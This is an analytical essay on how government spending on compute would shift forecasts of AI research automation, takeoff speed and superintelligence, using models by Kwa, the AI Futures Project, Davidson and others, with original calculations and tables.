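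Kwa meant several of these choices to be conservative. AI never takes over all the research, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and the model doesn't use the time horizon. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, though the note puts it in late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, in most simulated paths, software is at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

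The note's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time within its range. The modelled date moves most with β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and with the amount of effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The other parameters have modest effects. The analysis doesn't vary compute growth, which is assumed to be 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x, slowing to 1.25x by 2058. The note gives no date for any other compute path. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. His example of a wall is slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, combined with a lack of new methods.

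The equations are simple enough to run with different compute paths. The results below are original calculations that set every parameter to the middle of its range and assume that compute growth drops to 2x a year at the start of 2029. On the standard path, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033, slightly later than METR's median. Raising β to 0.9 moves the date to late 2034, which agrees with the note's date of 2034.

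If the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale from the start of 2027, to about 1.6x a year at first, 99% automation is delayed by more than five years, to the autumn of 2038. This delay is larger than the one caused by raising β to 0.9, so the path of compute is one of the most important inputs.

A jump at the start of 2027 has these effects if the new chips work at once and compute then grows at its normal rate:

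- With 1.3 times the compute, roughly what an Apollo-sized programme would add to the big technology companies' 2026 spending, 99% automation comes four to five months earlier.
- With 3.1 times, the equivalent for a $1.5 trillion programme, it comes about a year and a half earlier.
- With ten times, it comes three years earlier, around the start of 2030.

These savings are a little over twice the maximum savings calculated for jumps of the same size when compute grows 5x a year. The main reason is that compute in Kwa's model grows only 2x a year by the time AI approaches the milestone, so companies take more than three years to increase their compute tenfold on their own. Research also depends heavily on compute. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, ten times as much compute immediately makes research about five times as fast, before any gain from automation.

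A government that expects compute to keep growing 5x a year should use the smaller estimates of time saved. The case for spending is much better if it expects growth to slow to 2x a year, provided the chips arrive in time.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, has 33 parameters. It simulates one leading AI project and divides the project's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.

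Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The compute available for AI coders determines how much coding work they do. Extra coders have diminishing returns. With an exponent of about 0.5, a hundred times as much coding labour has only ten times the effect.

Experiment compute and coding labour together determine how many experiments the project can run, and each is less useful without the other. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. Research progress depends on the number of experiments and on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

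If coding labour and experiment compute had equal weights in the AI Futures Model, tenfold experiment compute would double the number of experiments, and a tenth of the compute would cut it to about 45%. Both figures are original calculations that use the model's median settings, apart from the equal weights. Because the response is nearly symmetrical, a published result for less experiment compute is a fair guide to the effect of more. The doubling is well below the fivefold speed-up in Kwa's model, which suggests that a jump in compute would save less time in the AI Futures Model. The gap narrows as AI takes over coding, because experiment compute becomes the limit once coding labour is abundant. Tenfold compute then gives close to 4.5 times the experiments.

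According to the AI Futures Project, software accounts for most of the progress in the majority of its simulations. A government could still affect that progress by supplying chips, since more compute for experiments produces better software.

### The date of a superhuman coder

The clearest published evidence on compute comes from comparing the group's new model with its earlier one, which supported *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Both models forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a project would be if it had 30 copies of each coder, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The earlier model, with median settings, put this in January 2027, while the new one puts it in December 2031.

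The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

- Slower projected growth in the leading project's compute and staff adds one year.
- Counting experiment compute as an input to research adds another.
- Giving AI a smaller role in research before it can do all the coding adds two.
- Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons, add one.

Only the slower growth is a change in supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had the leading company's compute growing 3.4x a year through December 2027, with global AI compute growing 2.25x a year and the company's share of it 1.5x. Compute grows more slowly in the later model, and after 2030 its path is close to the one in Kwa's model. Restoring the earlier growth rates should bring the date forward by about a year. But the published estimate of a year covers compute and staff together, so the effect of compute alone is smaller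 by an unknown amount. That estimate is also for a change in growth that lasts for years. A jump that left compute at the same level in 2031 would bring the date forward by more, because the project would have the extra compute from the start.

The one-year shift from experiment compute comes from a change in the model's structure. The old version treated labour as the only input to research, so adding people or AI coders sped it up without limit. In the new version they also need compute to test their ideas, which slows progress. But this change means government spending on chips can bring the date forward in a second way, by supplying compute for experiments.

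### Changes to the model in 2026

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed how its model represents training. Earlier versions applied a better algorithm to the leading AI immediately. The model now simulates the training run that developers need before they can use the improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The group says this lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. Estimating the effect of an increase would require the same simulation, but the group has not published such an estimate.

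The compute and staffing paths date from December 2025, and one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, says he has since become more optimistic about AI investment. The forecasts are also conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. That condition excludes a government slowing AI down, but it doesn't add a surge of public money, because the compute still comes from the December path.

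The update also added two ways to set the level of capability at which AI can replace a project's coding staff, a milestone the group calls the automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the second method, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, thinks that uplift is now 2x, that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder needs 20x. The amount above 1x must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone around May 2028.

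This simple version has no compute term, so its date would stay the same even if chip deliveries stopped, and a government can't use it to estimate the value of more chips. The full model does respond to compute, and it gives dates close to those of the simple one. The agreement among the methods is some reassurance about the date, but it is little evidence that the model responds correctly to compute, because all the methods that set the threshold feed into the same equations for research.

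### Compute compared with the other uncertain inputs

Small changes in how time horizons grow can shift the date by more than any of the compute changes. The AI Futures Model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At 1, every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute, while below 1 each needs a smaller increase than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress.

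Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and effective compute grows at a constant rate. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 1,000, take 40 months if the setting is 1, 26 months if it is 0.9 and 64 months if it is 1.1. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, by which time AI would outperform people on tasks of any length.

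METR reports that this one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa gives this sensitivity as a reason for leaving time horizons out of his own model, since he thinks they are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. The 2028 and 2049 dates are the extremes of a range, and the AI Futures Project's own forecasters lean towards easier doublings. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to equal doublings moves the date from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also doubled every four months, as it had recently, the date would be 2030.

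A jump in compute would save more time if each doubling of the time horizon is harder than the last, because the automated coder would then arrive later and more of the wait would fall in years when the model assumes slow compute growth. It would save the least time if horizons were about to rise steeply anyway, and a government would then also have the least time to build anything.

New evidence has moved the forecasts by more than a modest spending programme could. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the change came from new time-horizon measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Neither forecaster attributed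 any of the shift to compute.

Some of the adjustments are pure judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Tripling compute in Kwa's model moves the date earlier by about the same amount.

Uncertainty about the other inputs makes the date of automation hard to predict, but a forecaster who is unsure whether it will come in 2028 or 2049 may still be fairly confident that ten times as much compute would bring it forward. Of the models here, a jump in compute brings the date forward most in Kwa's, mainly because compute grows slowly after 2029 in that model.

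The shifts in the table refer to different milestones and different sizes of change, so the rows show the scale of each effect and are not a ranking.

| Model | Input changed | Milestone | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-slowdown model (Whitfill) | OpenAI's projected slowdown replaces the old compute trend | Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years later; about 2 with the lag in algorithms (original calculation) |
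| Compute-slowdown model (Whitfill) | Same | Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years later |
| Eight-parameter model (Kwa) | Compute growth halves from 2027 | 99% automation of AI research | More than 5 years later (original calculation) |
| Eight-parameter model (Kwa) | Compute jumps 1.3x in 2027 | Same | 4 to 5 months earlier (original calculation) |
| Eight-parameter model (Kwa) | Compute jumps 3.1x in 2027 | Same | About 1.5 years earlier (original calculation) |
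| Eight-parameter model (Kwa) | Compute jumps 10x in 2027 | Same | About 3 years earlier (original calculation) |
| AI Futures Model, compared with the AI 2027 model | Slower growth in compute and staff | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model, compared with the AI 2027 model | Experiment compute counts as a research input | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model, compared with the AI 2027 model | Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | Superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
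| AI Futures Model | New horizon data and a lower requirement, early 2026 | Automated coder | About 1.5 years earlier |
| AI Futures Model | Horizon doublings stop getting easier | Automated coder | 5 years later, with Kokotajlo's settings |
| AI Futures Model | Full range for how much easier or harder doublings get | Automated coder | From 2028 to 2049 |

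## Does extra compute still matter once AI does all the research?

Once AI systems do all AI research, better algorithms provide more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past rates of progress that this feedback could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI would then improve extremely fast without any new chips.

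Government spending on compute might still matter at full automation, because an explosion that can happen without new chips might happen sooner with them. The research equation gives the size of this speed-up.

### What the research equation implies

In Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate c × E^λ × A^(−β), where E is research input. After full automation, AI systems supply all the research labour, and the amount they supply is the compute that runs them, K, multiplied by A. Putting K × A in place of E gives:

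growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If K suddenly becomes k times as large and then stays flat, algorithms at any given level of A improve k^λ times as fast as they otherwise would. Every software gain therefore takes 1/k^λ as long. This derivation and the figures calculated from it below are original.

The extra compute shortens every stage of takeoff by the same proportion, whether r is above 1, so that progress accelerates, or below 1, so that it slows.

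Extra compute still increases research input when the research needs experiments, provided that the project gets more experiment compute too. A project with ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as much experiment compute has ten times the research input, however poorly one substitutes for the other. This assumes that doubling both doubles research input, and that experiments don't have to get bigger as AI models do.

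A larger training run also shortens the remaining time. If a milestone is four orders of magnitude away, a tenfold jump in training compute means algorithms have to supply only three of the four. At r = 1, where algorithms improve at a steady rate, that removes another quarter of the remaining time. The calculations below leave this gain out, so they somewhat understate the speedup for a project that also enlarges its training runs.

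### Why the effect can be larger than before automation

Before automation, extra compute lets human researchers run more experiments but doesn't add researchers. On Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's figures for OpenAI, compute has about a third of the weight in research, so ten times the compute raises research input by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. At λ = 0.5, research then goes about 1.5 times as fast.

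After full automation, the same chips also run the AI researchers, so research input rises tenfold and research goes 3.2 times as fast. At λ = 1, the speed-up is 2.2 times before automation and 10 times afterwards.

Hiring human experts is also slow, whereas a project whose researchers are AI systems can run more copies of them as soon as it has the chips.

### Ten years, twelve months and three months

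The crossing is the time from full automation to some later milestone, such as superintelligence. A jump in compute shortens the crossing by a proportion of its length. The table shows the effect of a tenfold jump on crossings of three lengths at λ = 0.5. In the second column, compute would otherwise have stayed flat. In the last two, it would have kept growing, and the jump comes on top of that growth.

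| Crossing without the jump | With the jump, compute otherwise flat | With the jump, compute growing 2.5x a year | With the jump, compute growing 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.2 years | 7.5 years | 8.6 years |
| 12 months | 3.8 months | 4.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 3 months | about 1 month | about 1 month | about 1 month |

The figures for growing compute come from the equation:

k^λ × (e^(λnT′) − 1) = e^(λnT) − 1

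T is the length of the crossing without the jump, T′ its length with the jump, and n the growth rate of compute in natural-log units.

Compute growth makes a large difference to the ten-year case. A project whose compute grows 5x a year would have ten times as much within 1.4 years anyway, so the jump saves only that much time. The jump cuts the crossing from 10 years to 3.2 only if the supply of chips has stopped growing. A three-month crossing ends before ordinary growth can add much compute, so the jump has about the same effect in all three columns.

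### When spending hardly matters

Spending saves little time if the crossing is already short. If a government pays for ten times the compute, a three-month crossing shortens by about two thirds, or two months.

It also saves nothing if the chips arrive after the crossing ends. If they arrive partway through, the jump shortens only the time that remains:

time saved = time remaining when the chips start work × (1 − 1/k^λ)

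If a tenfold jump takes effect six months into a twelve-month crossing, the remaining six months shrink to about two, and the whole crossing takes eight. A new data centre for tens of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, so one ordered on the day AI takes over research would probably be finished too late to speed up a twelve-month crossing, but chips that are already running could be pooled in time.

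So spending after full automation is worthless only under particular conditions, and the main question is how long the crossing would take without it.

### How long would the crossing take?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes that training compute doesn't increase at all. It starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its median date for superintelligence is about a year later, in April 2028. For each step towards superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of compute, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work, which increases during the step.

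| Step | Time for humans alone | AI's speed-up at the start | Median date at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5x | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x | April 2028 |

AI research is fully automated once there is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence follows nine months later. A tenfold increase in compute at λ = 0.5 would cut that gap to about three months, if the chips were running by July 2027.

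The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Extra compute could save a few weeks if superintelligence arrives at the early end of that range, and years if it arrives at the late end.

In their account of the first step, a superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but research as a whole goes only five times as fast, because somebody still has to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. More compute would shorten part of the wait for experiments.

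Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider why the first superhuman coder might not be a superhuman researcher:

- They put a 30% chance on the missing skills needing more training compute than the coder did, unless algorithms improve enough to make up the difference. People alone would need about five years for this. Extra chips could directly replace some of the missing algorithmic progress.
- They put a 25% chance on the skills needing new training environments that cost no more compute. The delay would then come from designing and testing the environments, and chips would help much less.
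- They put a 30% chance on a scientific obstacle, such as an AI that needs too much data to learn. Chips would help only by speeding up the research.

The remaining 15% is the chance that the first superhuman coder already has the researcher's skills.

#### What growing compute adds

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion also assumes that compute stops growing once AI can do all AI research. In discussing the model, Davidson and Houlden considered what continued compute growth would add.

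On a conservative estimate, growth in compute contributes about half of current AI progress, so it would add half a year's worth of progress to each calendar year. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise produce four years' progress in one year would produce 4.5. This estimate treats compute and algorithms as separate, but faster growth in compute also speeds up software research. If r is 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually produces one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, so growth in compute adds a full year's worth of progress instead of half.

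The same reasoning gives the long-run effect of a jump in compute when r is below 1 and the explosion fizzles out. The extra compute improves the algorithms, which adds AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again by a smaller amount. These gains add up to r + r² + r³ + ..., or r/(1−r), so a jump of k eventually makes algorithms k^(r/(1−r)) times as efficient as they would have been. At r = 0.5, a tenfold jump makes them ten times as efficient. If people did the research and compute had a third of the weight, the same jump would make them only about 1.5 times as efficient.

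If r is above 1, Davidson and Houlden's discussion suggests that progress speeds up roughly in proportion to compute, with three times the compute making it two to three times as fast. Ten years' worth of progress might then take six months instead of twelve. But the total after twelve months might rise only from ten years' worth to eleven, because returns to research fall as the explosion proceeds and progress slows soon after r drops below 1.

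The model also has a variant in which AI's contribution builds up gradually while compute grows in the background. One of the modellers was surprised that it produced notably faster explosions, and thinks it is probably the best version, though it needs more testing. Compute is still meant to stop growing at full automation, but users can approximate later growth by choosing a larger initial speed-up.

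#### The AI Futures Model after full automation

The AI Futures Model includes growth in compute. In its median run, improvements in research taste alone don't cause an explosion. After full automation, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, successive doublings get faster, and in 17%, each takes no more than about 70% as long as the last, the pace in the older *AI 2027* model.

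Many of the other runs still reach superintelligence quickly because compute keeps growing. In some, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after further increases in compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware.

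Takeoff in the model is also slower when it starts later. When the automated coder arrives in January 2040, superintelligence follows four years and two months later. Changing a different setting so that the coder arrives in December 2039 gives the same interval. When horizon doublings get easier and the coder arrives sooner, the interval is about two years and eight months. The modellers think the main reason is that compute grows more slowly in later years, although a later start also makes automation rise more gradually with effective compute.

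At the model's median settings, a tenfold jump in compute after full automation gives about 4.5 times as many experiments. It also allows a training run ten times as large, which improves the AI's research taste by a factor of 10^0.248, or about 1.8. Together these make software research about eight times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.9 on compute. This estimate ignores the model's upper limits on taste, and the project would have to train the larger AI before its taste improved.

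### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson's claim requires a loop strong enough to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors test a version of this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean progress in AI that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

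- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort (the same ratio as r);
- the rise in research effort for each unit of AI capability;
- the rise in capability for each unit of algorithmic efficiency.

They take the first quantity, how fast algorithms improve relative to research inputs, to be about 1, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. For the third, they use Epoch AI's capability index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The second would then have to be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research at least about 15% more productive.

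The available evidence suggests that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

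The result of this comparison depends on uncertain growth rates. If algorithms improve 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

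These figures describe research that people still mostly direct. The paper's equations can also be used to estimate the feedback under full automation. In them, effective AI labour is the number of copies multiplied by C^γ, where C is capability and γ is 0.15 to 0.3. One extra index point then raises effective labour as much as 15% to 30% more copies would. If running AI researchers made up the whole cost of research, each point would raise research effort by 15% to 30%, and the loop would just about sustain itself. If two thirds of the cost went on experiments, each point would add only 5% to 10%, which is below the 15% threshold. This estimate may understate the feedback because it leaves out a second loop, in which better algorithms make each copy cheaper to run.

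Even a self-sustaining loop may not last, because AI will probably improve some parts of training much faster than others. If two processes each used half of a training run's compute and AI cut one process's compute use to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until AI also improved the second process. Cunningham and his co-authors call these temporary bursts of progress growth spurts. Extra chips would bring forward the gains from a growth spurt, and once it ended, extra compute would again be one of the main ways to make progress.

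The strength of the loop matters for spending because it determines how long the crossing takes. The table shows how long algorithms take to become 10,000 times as efficient. It assumes that they improve ten times as fast as 3x a year at the moment of full automation, that λ is 0.5, that compute is otherwise flat and that r stays constant.

| Returns to software research (r) | Without extra compute | With ten times the compute |
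|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 3.2 months |
| 0.7 | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 5.7 years |

Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would put the crossing in the top part of the table, where a tenfold jump would save several months. Their intervals also include 0.5, at which the same jump would save more than a decade.

### Can AI researchers make up for too few experiments?

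The estimates of r in the table assume that AI labour can replace all the research input, including the experiments. Eth and Davidson recognise two obstacles to rapid progress: training an AI from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often needs experiments that use a lot of compute. They find possible workarounds for both. Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute, so his conditions for an explosion could be met even with a shortage of compute for experiments or training.

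If experiments count for a fixed share of research, the loop is weaker than you would expect from r, because better algorithms add AI researchers but not chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, acceleration in this case requires r × (1 − γ) > 1, where γ is now the weight of experiment compute. If γ is one third, r has to be above 1.5, which is near the middle of Chan and colleagues' central estimates.

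Whitfill and Wu's paper also estimates how well labour can replace research compute. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Researchers' pay rose while the price of compute fell. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

They ran the test in two ways:

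- In the first, research input depends on the raw amount of compute. The elasticity of substitution comes out at 2.58. Any value above 1 means that enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute, so a software explosion is possible.
- In the second, research input depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grow, each experiment costs more. The elasticity comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

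In the second case, a software explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which makes research compute nine times training compute. If the ratio also changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of large experiments constant.

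The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 under a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make labour and compute weak complements rather than substitutes.

#### What a shortage of experiments means for spending

A bottleneck in compute makes a government's chips more useful. If the first version of the research equation is right but the elasticity is below 1, compute alone eventually limits research once AI labour is abundant. Software progress then slows down, but ten times the compute still makes it 10^λ times as fast as it would otherwise be.

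In the second version, the effect depends on how the project uses the chips. The number of large experiments it can run is its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training run. If both grow tenfold, this number doesn't change. With labour already abundant, algorithms would improve no faster than before, and the project would gain only one order of magnitude of effective compute, from its larger training run. If the project instead kept its training runs at the old size and put the new chips into research, it could run at least ten times as many experiments and speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of at least 10^λ. Buying compute for a single enormous run would therefore be a poor choice for a government in that position.

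Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that companies could test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of compute and labour. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much faster does ten times the compute make research?

The effect of a jump also depends on the parallel-research exponent, λ. The other models and estimates put it between 0.4 and 1.40, and the AI Futures Model implies about 0.9 after full automation. All these values are based on human researchers or on judgement. AI researchers could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because many would be copies of the same system.

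One experiment suggests that adding AI labour can quickly stop helping. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of their experiments. This result comes from a single run on one small model, and better AI might find improvements that these agents missed. But if more capable systems behave the same way, a government could buy ten times the compute and get little more research from it.

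Some work also has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research. Such limits lengthen the crossing, which makes time savings more valuable, but they also lower λ, which makes extra compute less effective at saving time.

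The table shows how λ changes the result for a crossing that would take twelve months with flat compute. Adding an Apollo-sized programme to the big technology companies' 2026 spending would be roughly a 1.3x jump. Pooling the five leading developers' chips would be a 3.5x jump compared with OpenAI alone.

| λ | 1.3 times the compute | 3.5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 months | 9.3 months | 7.6 months |
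| 0.5 | 10.5 months | 6.4 months | 3.8 months |
| 0.9 | 9.5 months | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |

At λ = 0.5, the Apollo-sized programme saves about a month and a half, close to the one to two months it saves before automation. The true figure would be a little smaller, because a 1.3x rise in spending takes time to become a 1.3x rise in the stock of chips. Pooling saves three to eight months across the range of λ.

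## Does the timing of a jump change the speed of takeoff or only its date?

A jump in compute years before AI does much research brings the whole takeoff forward and leaves its length about the same, while a jump during takeoff shortens it. The exception is an early jump that comes from concentrating existing chips in a single training run, which makes takeoff start sooner but last longer.

### Taking a larger share and making more chips

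A government can enlarge the biggest training run by paying for more chips or by gathering more of the existing ones into it.

Gathering chips is much faster. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the share of AI chips used in the largest training run grew about tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He expects slower growth in future because spreading one run efficiently over more chips gets harder. He can imagine a determined buyer raising the share a hundredfold in one year, but also a tenfold rise taking four years.

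Chip production, by contrast, doubles about every three years on his rates. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, lists advanced packaging, a late step in chip manufacturing, as one of the current constraints. According to the same forecast, a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity by planning three to five years ahead. Large data centres are also slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

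The faster route is limited by how much the world's chips can compute. For Davidson's report, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, spent about ten hours estimating that amount for one year. His figures run from 2 × 10^28 FLOP for separate graphics processors to 2 × 10^29 FLOP when the processors in phones and other devices are included. Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use about 10% of the year's total, for example by using 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest public run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so he estimated that runs could become 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. He warns that the chip estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

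With that much room to increase spending, a single buyer could cause a very fast takeoff. Davidson describes a buyer making a deal with Nvidia or TSMC for most of a year's chip output and training a model with 100 times as much compute as any earlier one. If the effective compute gap were a factor of 100 or less, AI could go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them in one step.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) attributes most of its simulated takeoffs of less than a year to this combination of a small gap and plenty of room. The two tend to go together because, if full automation needs relatively little compute, the gap can't be very large and the biggest run will probably still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts.

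### Why early spending can slow takeoff

This example applies Davidson's growth rates to a project that uses its room at different times. It assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude and room of one, as in the earlier simplified version of his model. The figures are original calculations, and at first they leave out AI's help with research.

The project's larger share of the world's chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. Ordinary growth in the number of chips, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency takes 8.9 years to cover the other three. The crossing takes that long whether the project gets the extra share on the first day or over three years, because ordinary growth still has to cover the same three. A tenfold rise in the world's total supply of chips covers another order of magnitude and cuts the crossing to 5.9 years.

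If the project takes the larger share years before AI can do 20% of tasks, AI reaches that level about three years sooner. Ordinary growth then has to cover all four orders of magnitude, so takeoff lasts 11.8 years. Full automation comes on the same date as before, since the project would have used the larger share by then anyway.

The effect is greatest when the gap is small. With a gap of one order of magnitude and room of one order of magnitude, takeoff lasts 1.5 years if the share rises gradually. If a buyer takes the whole share at once, takeoff lasts only as long as the training run. If the room is already gone when takeoff begins, takeoff lasts three years. Davidson points out that scaling up training runs beforehand is a sure way to prevent the sudden jump.

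#### Adding AI's help

AI's contribution to research changes the result for the date. Suppose AI does 20% of research at the start of takeoff and another 20 percentage points for each order of magnitude, while people concentrate on the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the work, progress is then 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or 1.25 times at 20% and 1.67 times at 40%. Davidson guesses about 1.3 and 1.8 in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

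Over the whole crossing, 1 − f averages 0.4, so ordinary growth covers the gap in 40% of the time it would take without AI's help. This matches the speed-up of about 2.5 times in Davidson's simulations. The table applies this speed-up to the gap of four orders of magnitude with room of one. AI's help speeds up ordinary growth but not the rise in the share.

| When the project takes the larger share | Takeoff without AI's help | Takeoff with AI's help | Date of full automation, with AI's help |
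|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, from the 20% level | 8.9 years | 3.2 years | (baseline) |
| All at once, at the 20% level | 8.9 years | 2.7 years | 6 months sooner |
| All at once, years before the 20% level | 11.8 years | 4.7 years | 17 months sooner |

When AI helps with research, using the available room for spending growth early gives the longest takeoff and the earliest full automation. Bigger training runs produce useful AI researchers sooner, and those researchers have more time to speed up later progress.

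### One jump at three dates

The same calculation works for a jump from new chips. Here the project has no room left, so takeoff takes 4.7 years without a jump, close to the five years in Davidson's best-guess run. The chips in the largest run then suddenly increase tenfold. The last column assumes that AI would otherwise need 12 months to get from full automation to superintelligence.

| When the tenfold jump arrives | Full automation comes sooner by | Time from 20% to 100% | Time from full automation to superintelligence |
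|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | | 4.7 years | 12 months |
| Years before AI does any research | 3 years | 4.7 years | 8 to 12 months |
| When AI can do 20% of tasks | 2 years | 2.7 years | 8 to 12 months |
| When AI can do 60% of tasks | 11 months | 3.8 years | about 8 months |
| On the day of full automation | 0 | 4.7 years | 3.8 months |

A jump saves the time the project would have spent on its next order of magnitude. Earlier jumps save more because that time shrinks as AI takes over more research. An order of magnitude takes about three years before AI helps at all, two years just after the 20% level, and under four months just before full automation.

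An early jump doesn't change the length of takeoff, because the 20% level and full automation both arrive three years sooner. A jump at the 20% level shortens takeoff the most, because takeoff starts there and all of the time saved comes from between the two levels. A jump after full automation can only shorten the time to superintelligence, which it multiplies by 1/k^λ, with λ = 0.5 in the table.

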